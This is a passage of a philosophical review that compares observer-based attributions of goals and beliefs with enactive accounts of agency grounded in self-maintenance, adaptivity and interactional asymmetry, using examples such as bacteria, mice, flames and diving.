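For a deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment that gives the success signal with probability 3/4 at each step, but makes success impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it in fact does. The system itself will eventually succeed with probability 1. A system that departed from this behaviour at the first step would succeed with probability 3/4, and one that departed at the second step with probability 15/16. Every departure lowers the probability of success, so the actual behaviour is the only best one. By this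 method, a stone lying on the ground behaves just like a rational agent that believes it will lose any chance of success if it moves.

The same behaviour usually fits many tasks, and these can imply different changes in the system's beliefs. Suppose a system's first step succeeds nine times out of ten. Success takes it to place X and failure takes it to place Y, but it can't tell the two apart. In X it would need action P to succeed again, and in Y it needs action Q to succeed at all. Since it only has to succeed once, it should choose Q. That choice fits two descriptions of its beliefs. An observer can say that the system updates its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded, and so believes it is in Y, or that it believes it is probably in X, where nothing it does matters any more.

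### Whether this makes attribution trivial

If being an agent only meant behaving in the best way for some task, everything would be an agent. McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. They don't conclude that the intentional stance is empty, and they acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework identifies which beliefs and goals an observer can consistently attribute, but not which attributions are better. They doubt that it will often help to explain a real system by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that the solution lies in bounded rationality, which means judging a system against others with similar limits on memory or other resources.

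A goal can specify a random behaviour when the system's memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues consider a driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. A driver who always turns off will leave at the first exit, and one who never turns off will miss the second. Tossing a fair coin at every exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other behaviour does as well for a driver without memory.

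But limits on memory alone can't remove the trivial attributions. The environment that punishes every departure from a system's actual behaviour makes that behaviour better than all alternatives, including those open to systems with little memory. The stone's supposed belief contains a complete description of what the stone does, so it can't be shorter than that description. "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter than AlphaGo's list of numbers. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is more efficient than an item-by-item record. His criterion therefore supports the attribution to AlphaGo but not the one to the stone.

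An attribution theorist can accept the mathematical result on these terms, since Dennett never claimed that a consistent attribution was enough. But a formal version of the attribution view then needs a measure of how simple a goal is. McGregor and colleagues don't provide one, and the measure that Orseau and colleagues propose depends on the choice of programming language.

### Checking the internal states

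Perhaps an observer could rule out the trivial attributions by looking inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose such a test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, a decision-maker must choose actions that bring rewards without seeing the full state of the world. The observer supplies a POMDP, including its hidden states, probabilities and rewards, and a map that assigns a belief to each internal state of the system.

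The machine passes if it meets two conditions. When an input moves it from one internal state to another, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief and taking the input into account. And in each internal state m, its output must be the best action given the belief assigned to that state:

output(m) = best action for belief(m)

Suppose there is sugar on the left or the right, and a sensor indicates the correct side 80 per cent of the time. A machine adds one to a counter when the sensor indicates left and subtracts one when it indicates right. It points left if the count is above zero and right otherwise. The observer supposes that pointing to the correct side brings a reward, and can interpret a count of c as the belief that the odds of the sugar being on the left are 4 to the power c. Each "left" signal should multiply these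 odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and adding one to the count does that. The machine always points to the more probable side, or to one of two equally probable sides, so it passes the test.

The beliefs need only be consistent, not true. The machine would pass even if there were no sugar anywhere and the sensor were broken. It would also pass if the observer assumed that the sensor was right only 60 per cent of the time and used odds of 1.5 to the power c, so the test doesn't show how confident the machine is.

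In another way, the test is very strict. A counter that stopped at 3 would fail on both of these interpretations, because another "left" signal should strengthen the belief but would leave the count unchanged. Biehl and Virgo require exact updating and exactly optimal action, so an animal that reasoned fairly well could easily fail. They say that they chose their assumptions for precision, not because the assumptions are realistic for living organisms.

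Despite this strictness, any deterministic machine with a finite number of possible inputs passes on at least one interpretation. The observer can suppose that the hidden world is a copy of the machine's workings that changes in step with the machine, that the machine always knows the copy's state, and that in each state the machine is rewarded for whatever it does. On this interpretation, the beliefs update correctly and every action is the best one. Knowing the internal states limits which beliefs an observer can assign to them, but the observer still needs a reason to prefer the interpretation about sugar to the one about the copy.

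### How much a goal improves prediction

An exact test works poorly for systems that pursue a goal imperfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The paper calls this maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

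The observer first draws a causal model of the situation, marks some variables in it as decisions, and writes down a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the goal. For every level of success that is possible, the observer then finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these behaviours give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β stands for how rational the system is. It is zero for random behaviour, and grows as the system chooses the best action more reliably. The observer uses whichever of these behaviours predicts the system best and calculates

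goal-directedness = average of [log p(action) − log(1/number of possible actions)]

where p is the predicted probability of the action that the system took. If there are several decisions, the observer adds up the results.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. Doubling the value of the cheese would not change either score.

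A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure shows how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, whether they are good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects can add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. A more important limitation is that the measure compares a goal with random guessing, not with a simple mechanical rule. A thermostat that never failed would get the highest possible score for keeping a room warm, although the rule "if it is cold, start heating" predicts everything that the goal does. The comparison with devices addresses this problem, but maximum entropy goal-directedness does not include that comparison.

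When the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues allow a whole class of utility functions, and the observer uses whichever best predicts the system's behavior. If the class is large enough to include a function that rewards exactly what the system does in each situation, any deterministic system gets the highest score, and the triviality problem returns.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. They say that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result depends on how the observer models the mouse's influence. In fact, the formula gives zero for every behaviour in both cases. When all behaviours have the same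 expected utility, the only prediction available is the most random behaviour, which does no better than chance. But in a maze without cheese, a mouse that badly wants cheese gets the same score as one that doesn't care, and the observer would have to add cheese to tell them apart.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and all three goals may predict its run equally well. An observer can separate some of them by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but some further distinction always remains untested. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right insofar as the question "how goal-directed is the mouse?" has no answer until someone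 specifies a goal and a model. But two observers who specify the same ones and watch the same mouse will calculate the same number, so the answer isn't a matter of taste.

The model becomes much harder to specify when several systems react to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If the first mouse sees the second walk away, its best response depends on whether the second is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's behaviour may also depend on what it expects the first to conclude. Game theory has methods for calculating what each mouse should do, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. As Rajcic and Søgaard point out, an observer's failure to finish the calculation doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

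## How a system sets its own boundary and norms

In the calculations above, an observer decided beforehand what counted as the system and which goals it might have. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a genuine agent determines both itself. Under their individuality condition, a system must produce and maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Under their normativity condition, some outcomes must be better or worse for the system itself, whatever anyone else wants from it. They also require interactional asymmetry, which concerns whether the system or its surroundings regulates the coupling between them.

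### The regress of observers

Someone can call a table, a lamp, a pen and a computer one system, a "workplace", but only because it suits them to group them that way. Nothing about the lamp ties it to the pen. Physical links don't fully settle what belongs to a system. Screws and hooks hold a clock together, but Barandiaran and colleagues argue that what belongs to it "as a clock" remains unclear until someone says what the clock is for. They say the same of most robots. A robot's frame makes it move as one piece, but an engineer judges whether it works well.

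Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define its own individuality. An observer is also a system, and has to be distinct from its surroundings before it can observe anything. If every system got its boundary from an observer, a second observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, a third would have to draw the second's, and the explanation would never end. Barandiaran and colleagues build on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who contrasted the identity that people give to an artefact with the identity that a living thing owns.

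The regress argument works against the claim that every boundary comes from an observer, but it doesn't show that every agent draws its own. A robot could get its boundary from engineers who draw their own, and the regress would then stop after one step. To exclude the robot, Barandiaran and colleagues need the further premise that a system can't act if something else set its boundary, and the regress doesn't establish that. The regress also doesn't show that a system must produce its own boundary for that boundary to be independent of observers. Forces hold an atomic nucleus together whether or not anyone observes it, and the nucleus does nothing to produce them.

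Dennett can avoid the regress because his real patterns exist whether or not anyone describes them. If the most efficient description of a mouse in a cage treats the mouse and the cage as separate things, no actual observer has to draw the boundary between them. The regress therefore refutes only a crude attribution view, on which attributing agency creates the agent. The engagement view still needs a positive argument, which starts with cells because they seem to literally make their own boundaries.

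### How a cell makes its membrane

A cell's membrane consists mainly of lipids, molecules with one end that attracts water and another that repels it. The cell has to keep making these lipids, but in water they line up by themselves in a double layer with the water-repelling ends in the middle.

Proteins in a cell's membrane let nutrients in. Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, break the nutrients down into small building blocks and release energy. Other enzymes use these to make new lipids, which slot into the membrane, so that it grows and replaces what it loses. The cell therefore makes its own boundary, unlike a soap bubble, which contains nothing that makes soap. The membrane in turn keeps the enzymes and their ingredients from drifting apart, which would almost stop the reactions that make lipids.

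As a cell makes itself, it also determines which parts of the world matter to it. A sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium has enzymes that can break it down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say that a living system specifies its own environment, which is more than what an observer finds outside the system.

Maturana and Varela coined the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", for a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary. Later researchers built the enactive approach, a main source of the engagement view, partly on this idea. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) warn against equating the two, because the enactive approach extends the original theory and may even depart from it.

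One reason for the changes is that "self-making" is vague. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that the theory of autopoiesis doesn't specify what kind of circularity self-making involves. Many natural processes are circular. In the water cycle, water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back, and each step leads to the next, but hardly anyone would say that the cycle makes itself in the way a cell does.

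### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio distinguish processes from constraints. A process changes or uses up whatever takes part in it, as when a cell breaks down sugar. Something is a constraint on a process if, over the time the process takes, it affects how the process goes and the features responsible for that effect stay unchanged. Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas otherwise it would only diffuse, and delivering it doesn't change their shape. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up. Without the enzyme, the reaction would still be possible but might take centuries.

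Whether something is a constraint depends on the time scale. An enzyme binds to other molecules and changes during a reaction, but returns to its original state by the end. Over much longer periods, enzymes decay and the cell has to replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second guides a process that produces or repairs the first. Closure of constraints is an organisation in which each constraint depends on others in the system and helps to maintain others.

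A loop that starts at the membrane shows how this works:

1. The membrane is a constraint on diffusion. It holds together the ingredients from which the cell makes its ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, and its messenger RNA, the copies of genes that specify which protein to build.
2. The ribosomes and the messenger RNA are constraints on the building of enzymes. They determine what the cell builds, and both are still there afterwards.
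3. One of these enzymes is a constraint on the making of lipids.
4. The new lipids repair and extend the membrane.

Matter and energy constantly pass through this loop, so the cell is open to its surroundings, but the set of dependences among its constraints is closed. The water cycle has no comparable loop, because it is mainly a chain of changes in the same water. A ball rolling down a slope doesn't have one either, because the ball does nothing to maintain the slope that guides it. Montévil and Mossio also point out that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart, whereas a cell's components soon would.

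In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) use closure to define the functions of an organism's parts as those effects that belong to a closed loop of dependence. By this standard, pumping blood is a function of the heart, because the blood feeds tissues that help keep the heart going. Making a thumping noise isn't, because nothing in the body depends on it.

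Barandiaran and colleagues use a similar idea, applied to processes, to define where a system ends. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. Sunlight warming a pond affects the bacteria in it but doesn't depend on them, so it belongs to their environment. Barandiaran and colleagues call this criterion objective.

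The criterion may give more than one answer, though. A plant and the only insect that pollinates it also depend on each other, so the criterion might place both within one boundary. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, accept that symbioses and ecosystems might realise closure. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept overlapping systems, since they expect most natural agents to involve several levels of self-maintenance, from metabolism to social life. But then anyone asking where "the" agent ends has to say which level they mean, and it is not obvious that the system itself determines that level.

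### From precariousness to norms

A cell can fail to repair its membrane, but a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. This difference is supposed to come from precariousness. A system is precarious if the processes that make it up would die out without the organisation they sustain, so it lasts only as long as it keeps working, unlike a rock, which lasts without doing anything.

A living system is precarious, meaning that it continues to exist only if certain things happen, such as the repair of its membrane. Its own activity affects whether they happen. So its organisation, rather than anyone's opinion of it, divides outcomes into those that help it continue and those that don't. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that the organism has norms, in that there is something it "ought to do", for itself and not for an observer.

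A robot vacuum cleaner that misses a patch of dirt fails by its owner's standard. The robot is no worse off, since dirt on the floor doesn't affect its motors. A bacterium that swims away from its food fails by a standard that it would have even if no biologist had ever seen a bacterium.

Norms also help to separate actions from other movements. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of tremors in Parkinson's disease. The person's body produces the tremors, but none of the person's norms guides them, so they aren't actions. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close for warmth, getting warm is good by the kitten's own standard, but it is the mother who acts. A system's norms determine what counts as success for it, whoever brings that success about.

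The norms need not concern immediate survival. An imbalance can require a response long before it threatens the system's existence, and Barandiaran and colleagues also allow for norms that belong to habits or social life. An individual may adopt a norm from other people, as long as following or breaking it makes a difference to the individual.

### Regulation before the limit

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that self-production alone can't support this account of norms. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, so the definition of autopoiesis can tell us when a cell dies but gives no basis for calling one state of a living cell better than another.

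Suppose a cell dies when its energy store reaches zero. A cell with ten units and a cell with one unit are both producing themselves, so they are doing equally well in terms of autopoiesis. Now suppose two cells each have four units left and are losing one every minute. One carries on as before and dies after four minutes. The other detects the fall, slows its growth and swims off to look for food. Both are autopoietic until the first cell dies, but only the second treats running low as a problem.

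The second cell has what Di Paolo calls adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that move it towards the limits of its viability from changes that move it away, and it acts to reverse the harmful ones before it reaches a limit. The right response depends on the direction of change as well as the present state, so four units calls for a different response when the level is falling than when it is rising. An action then has a beginning, when the system detects a harmful tendency and starts to respond, and an end, when it has reversed the tendency and stops responding.

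*E. coli* has some of the machinery this requires, since it responds to changes in concentration over time. But such a mechanism might follow a fixed rule regardless of the condition of the rest of the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem like this would act as an external constraint on the system, because the system's own norms couldn't influence it. Their example of an agent is therefore a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism.

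Adaptivity makes the norms a matter of degree, whereas the requirement merely to stay in existence is all-or-nothing. A thermostat responds in the right pattern, but it does not need the temperature it maintains.

### Information that a system needs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure whether information matters to a system. Almost everything carries some information about its surroundings, in the sense that its state correlates with theirs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count a correlation as meaningful for a system only if the system needs it to go on existing. To find out, they imagine scrambling the correlation and checking what happens to the system's viability:

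value of information = viability with the correlation intact − viability after scrambling

Some birds hide food and remember where. If someone moved these birds at random to other parts of the forest, their memories would no longer match where their food was hidden, and more of them would die within a year. By contrast, swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble in a year, even though a rock's surface may carry traces of the field it came from.

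For a simpler case, suppose that food is equally likely to be on an animal's left or right. The animal has time to reach only one side, and it survives if and only if it finds the food. Its memory correctly records which side the food is on. It also correctly records the colour of a nearby rock, which is equally likely to be red or grey regardless of where the food is. Each record carries one bit of information, the amount that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

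Scrambling a record means replacing it with a random one, so that it matches the world only half the time. The animal still acts on what it remembers.

| Record scrambled | Bits of information left | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Rock's colour | 1 | 1 |
| Food's location | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

The value of the food record is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and that of the colour record is 1 − 1 = 0. One of the animal's two bits is meaningful, so its "semantic efficiency", as Kolchinsky and Wolpert call it, is 1/2. They describe a similar system with one bit about food and a thousand useless bits, whose efficiency would be 1/1001.

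This example simplifies Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, partly by using the probability of survival as the measure of viability, which they mention as an alternative. Their own measure of viability is negative entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a system's possible states are. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. Suppose every surviving animal ends up in the same state, while a dead one ends up in any of 1,024 equally likely states, which amounts to ten bits of entropy. If the animal's memory is intact, its final entropy is zero. If the memory is scrambled, the uncertainty about whether the animal survived contributes one bit, and the half chance that it is dead contributes half of the ten bits. The total is six bits, so the food record is worth six bits of viability.

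But if death always left the same remains, entropy would be zero both for an animal certain to die and for one certain to live. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee life. They use it because it connects viability to heat and work, and because it doesn't require listing all the states in which a bacterium is alive.

The example also scrambles one record at a time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead consider every way of merging states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart, and look for the one that preserves the least information without changing viability. In one of their models, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle has enough information to locate it exactly, which is 2.32 bits. Only 1.37 of those bits are meaningful, because the agent can eat food in any of the three middle places without moving and so doesn't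 need to tell those three apart.

Checking records separately can also miss information that matters for survival. If a bird remembers two stores of food and needs only one, scrambling both memories could kill it, even though scrambling either one alone changes nothing. The animal in the example also knows where the food is from the start, while a swimming bacterium keeps collecting information as it moves. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a separate measure for this second case, based on scrambling the continuing flow of information from the environment to the system.

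Under their measure, information can have negative value. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it, for example, would live longer if someone scrambled its information. In this sense, a system can get things wrong by the standard of its own survival, without an observer deciding what it was trying to do. The calculation still depends on an observer, however, because the scientist chooses the measure of viability, the time span and the line between system and environment.

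Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system might be an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of meaningful information. This criterion would include systems that don't make themselves. For example, a cleaning robot might have a map that keeps it from falling down the stairs. Scrambling the map would make the robot more likely to break, so the map has value by their measure, although the robot neither builds nor repairs any part of itself. The measure captures how much a system relies on information to stay intact. Someone who holds the engagement view would have to add individuality as a separate requirement.

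### Whether persistence can be a norm

A critic may accept all the biology but deny that it contains any norms. A bacterium will die unless it finds food, and a lake will dry up unless it rains, but neither fact seems to imply that anything ought to happen. The bacterium's molecules obey the laws of chemistry whether it lives or dies. In a paper on norms in the enactive approach, Barrett asks whether the approach restores real purposes to biology or only gives a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms seem to have them. Barrett also asks whether a norm that only forbids something can be enough. A norm such as "don't fall apart" rules out some outcomes but gives little guidance on what to do instead.

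Di Paolo's adaptivity partly answers the second question. A system that responds differently to improving and worsening conditions has a direction to go in as well as a limit to avoid. On the question of real purposes, the engagement theorist can point to a difference between the bacterium and the lake. The bacterium, whose survival is at stake, helps to produce itself through its own activity, whereas rain fills the lake whatever the lake does. This real difference explains why people talk about what is good for a bacterium but not what is good for a lake.

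The norm is a standard by which the bacterium can do well or badly, like the standard by which a plant in a dark cupboard is doing badly. It doesn't give anyone a reason to help the bacterium or show that the bacterium cares. Such a standard is probably enough for a definition of minimal agency, which needs only a difference between success and failure that doesn't depend on an observer's preferences. A theorist who wanted "norm" to mean more, such as something that matters from the organism's point of view, would need a further argument.

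A harder problem is that organisms often act against their own persistence. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a salmon may exhaust itself swimming upstream to spawn. If survival sets the norm, these acts count as failures, even though they seem to be successes. One alternative is to derive norms from evolution. As Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe this approach, a frog's response to small black spots is about flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies and reproduce. This easily accounts for the bee and the salmon. But it makes a system's norms depend on its history, and it doesn't clearly apply to a simple cell designed in a laboratory, even though that cell could starve as easily as any other.

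Barandiaran and colleagues could instead say that the bee's sting serves the colony, which may be a self-maintaining system at a larger scale. Their allowance for habits and social norms works the same way. A smoker's habit sustains itself but harms the smoker's body, so lighting a cigarette succeeds by the habit's norm and fails by the body's. This answers the counterexamples, but if any self-sustaining pattern can supply a norm, almost any behaviour will count as a success by some norm. The theory therefore needs an independent way to identify which patterns are present. Without one, it faces much the same problem as the observer-based view, in which an observer can always find a goal that fits the behaviour.

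### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame melts wax, the wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off the heat that melts more wax. Each process depends on another, supports another, and would stop in isolation. So the flame appears to meet the part of the definition from which Barandiaran and colleagues derive both individuality and normativity. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that persistence and a tendency to return to a stable state are too permissive as criteria for agency, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They think the important question is where the norms come from, and they reserve agency for systems that also anticipate what is coming and adjust how they interact with their surroundings accordingly.

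One reply is that a flame lacks closure of constraints. The wick guides the melted wax, but a candlemaker supplied it and the flame slowly destroys it. Wax and oxygen aren't constraints, because the flame uses them up. This reply is good but incomplete, because hot air rising from the flame draws in fresh air from below, and this current channels oxygen to the flame that keeps the current going. A defender of closure has to say that one structure maintaining itself this way isn't enough, and that closure requires several different constraints that maintain one another. Mossio and Bich consider closure very unlikely outside biology, but they say it is controversial whether self-organising physical systems have some simpler form of self-determination.

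Another reply appeals to regulation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine swapping hurricanes between different stretches of warm sea. An hour later, the hurricanes would be about as intact as if nobody had moved them, so they make little use of information about where they are. This result depends partly on the surroundings and time span chosen, and it might be different if the comparison included land or cold water and covered several days. But it does contrast with the case of the bird, which needs to know about its particular forest.

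Barandiaran and colleagues require some distance between a disturbance and the response to it, which separates the cell's self-regulation from what a flame does. When oxygen runs low under a glass, a flame shrinks, uses less oxygen and so burns for longer, rather like the cell that slows its growth when its energy store is falling. But the flame's shrinking is just the direct effect of having less oxygen. The cell has a separate mechanism that detects the shortage and triggers the response, and this mechanism could break down while the shortage continued.

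The requirement of regulation therefore does more than the requirement of self-maintenance to exclude flames as agents. An engagement theorist can even concede that a flame has norms in a very thin sense, and that oxygen is good for it much as sugar is good for a bacterium. But only the bacterium can detect that its supply is falling and respond.

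## What makes an interaction the system's own doing

A bacterium changes its surroundings as it feeds, and they change it. The same is true of anything that exchanges matter or energy with the world, so two-way influence can't distinguish acting from being acted on. Barandiaran and colleagues introduce interactional asymmetry to make that distinction. They illustrate the need for it with a cell undergoing passive osmosis, in which water crosses the membrane towards the side with more dissolved matter. The cell makes its own membrane, and the result may be good for it by its own standard. But the water would cross any similar membrane in the same way, so the osmosis isn't the cell's own doing.

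### Energy and influence

A cell can also pump ions out through its membrane. The pumps use the cell's chemical energy to push ions to the side where they are already more plentiful, though they would otherwise drift the other way. This suggests that in an interaction between a system and its surroundings, the one that gathers and directs the energy is the one that acts.

The main supplier of energy in an interaction is not necessarily the one acting. The wind carries a gliding bird, and the bird steers with slight wing movements that use very little energy. If supplying most of the energy were what made something the agent, the flight would be mostly the wind's doing, even when the bird is heading for a particular tree. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent often "surfs" outside forces instead of resisting them.

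Supplying the energy isn't enough for action either. In a Parkinson's tremor, the person's own muscles power the movement. Barandiaran and colleagues say the tremor meets the asymmetry condition, and they exclude it only because it follows none of the person's norms. This conflicts with their remark that an agent drives itself as a whole rather than being driven by an isolated mechanism inside it, since a tremor seems to come from such a mechanism. Judging asymmetry may require considering norms too. They nearly accept this when they say that further progress will probably require connecting the two conditions.

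Another approach uses statistics to find the source of influence. If changes in the system reliably precede and help to predict changes in its surroundings, perhaps the system is the one acting. Barandiaran and colleagues object that the usual measures rest on assumptions that often fail, such as that the statistical properties of the data stay the same over time. They also compare someone falling off a cliff with someone diving into the sea. After the first split second, gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the measurements would look almost the same. They admit that a large sample of nearly identical falls and dives might reveal the difference. The comparison therefore shows only that such statistics are a poor guide to a single event.

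### Changing the terms of the interaction

What the diver does in that split second is change the conditions under which body and world interact. Barandiaran and colleagues call this modulation, and express it in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. In the first two equations, the rate at which each changes depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions that shape this coupling, and p for those that the system can alter. In the third equation, the system's own state changes p during some period T. The asymmetry comes from the lack of a matching equation in which the environment changes p.

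For the bird, p could be the angle of its wings. Air and bird push on each other throughout the flight, but the bird sets the angle that determines the effect of the pushing. For the diver, p includes contact with the ground. Whether the diver's muscle movements start a dive depends on the rest of Q, since the same movements a few metres inland would only have produced a hop. The system doesn't have to modulate the coupling all the time, but it must do so systematically and repeatedly. In an extreme case, it may only be able to break the coupling off.

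A system regulates its interaction with its surroundings when it modulates that interaction to satisfy a norm. A tremor modulates how a person holds a cup, but it is regulation only when the person adjusts their grip to steady the cup and drink.

The equations don't determine which quantities belong in p. A modeller could treat the wing angle as part of the bird's state S, and the third equation would be absorbed into the first. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are hard to treat this way, but they concede that the choice is often the modeller's and call their account of asymmetry incomplete.

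In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia object that this account fixes the agent's boundary first and then adds modulation through variables chosen in advance. They suggest that an agent modulates its coupling by shifting its boundary. Their model has a sensor unit, a motor unit and an environment unit, which influence one another in a loop, plus an extra connection from motor back to sensor. They locate the boundary using Φ (phi), which measures how far a group of units constrains its own past and future as a whole, beyond what its parts would do separately. The group with the highest Φ counts as the individual.

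When the extra connection is weak, all three units together have the highest Φ. When it is strong, the sensor and motor do, but the pair is then practically blind to the environment. In between, the lead passes back and forth. Aguilera and colleagues propose to measure agency by this switching:

A = average of |ΔΦ| − |average of ΔΦ|

ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor–motor pair minus the Φ of the whole. If ΔΦ were always 0.1, A would be 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If it were 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, A would be 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. Simulated agents were also evolved to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. When the task wasn't trivial, the successful agents were close to a similar transition.

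This approach avoids assuming a boundary, but A measures only whether the boundary moves, not whether the system moves it for a purpose. The three units in the first model can score above zero even though nothing is good or bad for them. Aguilera and colleagues call the measure tentative.

### The full definition

Barandiaran and colleagues combine their three conditions in one definition. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

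1. S is an open autonomous system in E, which means that
   - S is a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the network;
   - the environment E consists of processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects;
   - S depends on certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which in turn depend on E.
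2. S modulates C adaptively, which means that
   - S alters the constraints that determine the coupling;
   - this change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

The first part covers individuality and normativity, and the second adds asymmetry. Read strictly, the clause about the environment excludes sunlight, which a pond bacterium can't affect. But elsewhere Barandiaran and colleagues say only that the system *might* affect the outside processes it depends on.

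The words "for a particular coupling" mean that a system can be an agent in one respect and not in another. A swimming bacterium is an agent in its interaction with sugar, but not when a current carries it along. The definition isn't circular, because it doesn't use "action" or "goal" as an undefined term.

The last clause makes it hard to account for mistakes. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a harmless chemical that triggers its sugar receptors but that it can't digest. The change in its swimming doesn't help to maintain anything, so on a literal reading the bacterium isn't acting, though it seems to be acting unsuccessfully. The natural fix is to ask what this kind of modulation usually does for the system. Answering that means looking at a history or a range of other situations, and someone has to say which ones count.

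### Direction without content

Many philosophers would explain the bacterium's movement towards sugar by mental content, meaning that something in the cell represents where the sugar is. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject this explanation in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). For them, a state has content only if it presents the world as being a certain way, and so can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. Correlation alone doesn't give a state content. The number of rings in a trunk correlates with the tree's age, but the rings can't be true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that basic minds, including those at work in much human perception and skilled movement, respond to such correlations without representing anything. On their view, content comes later, with language and shared practices.

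Hutto and Myin hold that a response can target a certain kind of thing because past dealings with such things shaped it. A frog's snapping, for example, targets flies because dealing with flies shaped it. If the frog snaps at a pellet, Hutto and Myin can say that it has missed its target without attributing to it a false belief that the pellet is a fly.

In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), Denis Walsh understands agency as a system's capacity to pursue goals by drawing on a repertoire of possible responses to its affordances. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for something the surroundings allow an animal to do. A thin branch affords perching to a sparrow but not to a cow, so an affordance depends on both the animal and the branch. A system has a goal if it keeps reaching the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. A biologist can establish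 this from the system's overall behaviour, which brings Walsh closer to Dennett than to Barandiaran and colleagues, who want to see the mechanism.

Actions that concern absent things are harder to explain without content. In experiments by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson in the 1990s, scrub jays hid both worms and peanuts. A few hours later they searched for the worms, which they prefer. After five days, long enough for the worms to rot, jays that had experience of worms rotting searched for the peanuts instead. The jays couldn't perceive the state of the buried worms, and it is natural to say that they remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Hutto and Myin would need to explain this by learned dispositions alone, which seems possible but strained. Even if they fail, the engagement view could still be true, because it requires only that *some* action be free of content,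 and the bacterium's behavior is a much better candidate than the jay's.

### Habits that keep themselves going

For Barandiaran and colleagues, norms can come from habits as well as from survival. The book chapter *Sensorimotor agency* proposes that an agent's own acts can make it the individual it is. On this view, ways of perceiving and moving can form a network in which each is precarious but helps to stabilise the others. A pianist's music reading and finger movements might be an example. Each keeps the other in practice, and both fade if the pianist stops playing.

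In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe purposive behaviour as the management of tensions within a "goal heterarchy", an arrangement in which no goal permanently has priority. They offer this as an alternative to explaining purpose by evolutionary selection. On this account, a pianist's wrong note can be an error by the standard of the playing itself, even though wrong notes never threatened the survival of the pianist's ancestors.

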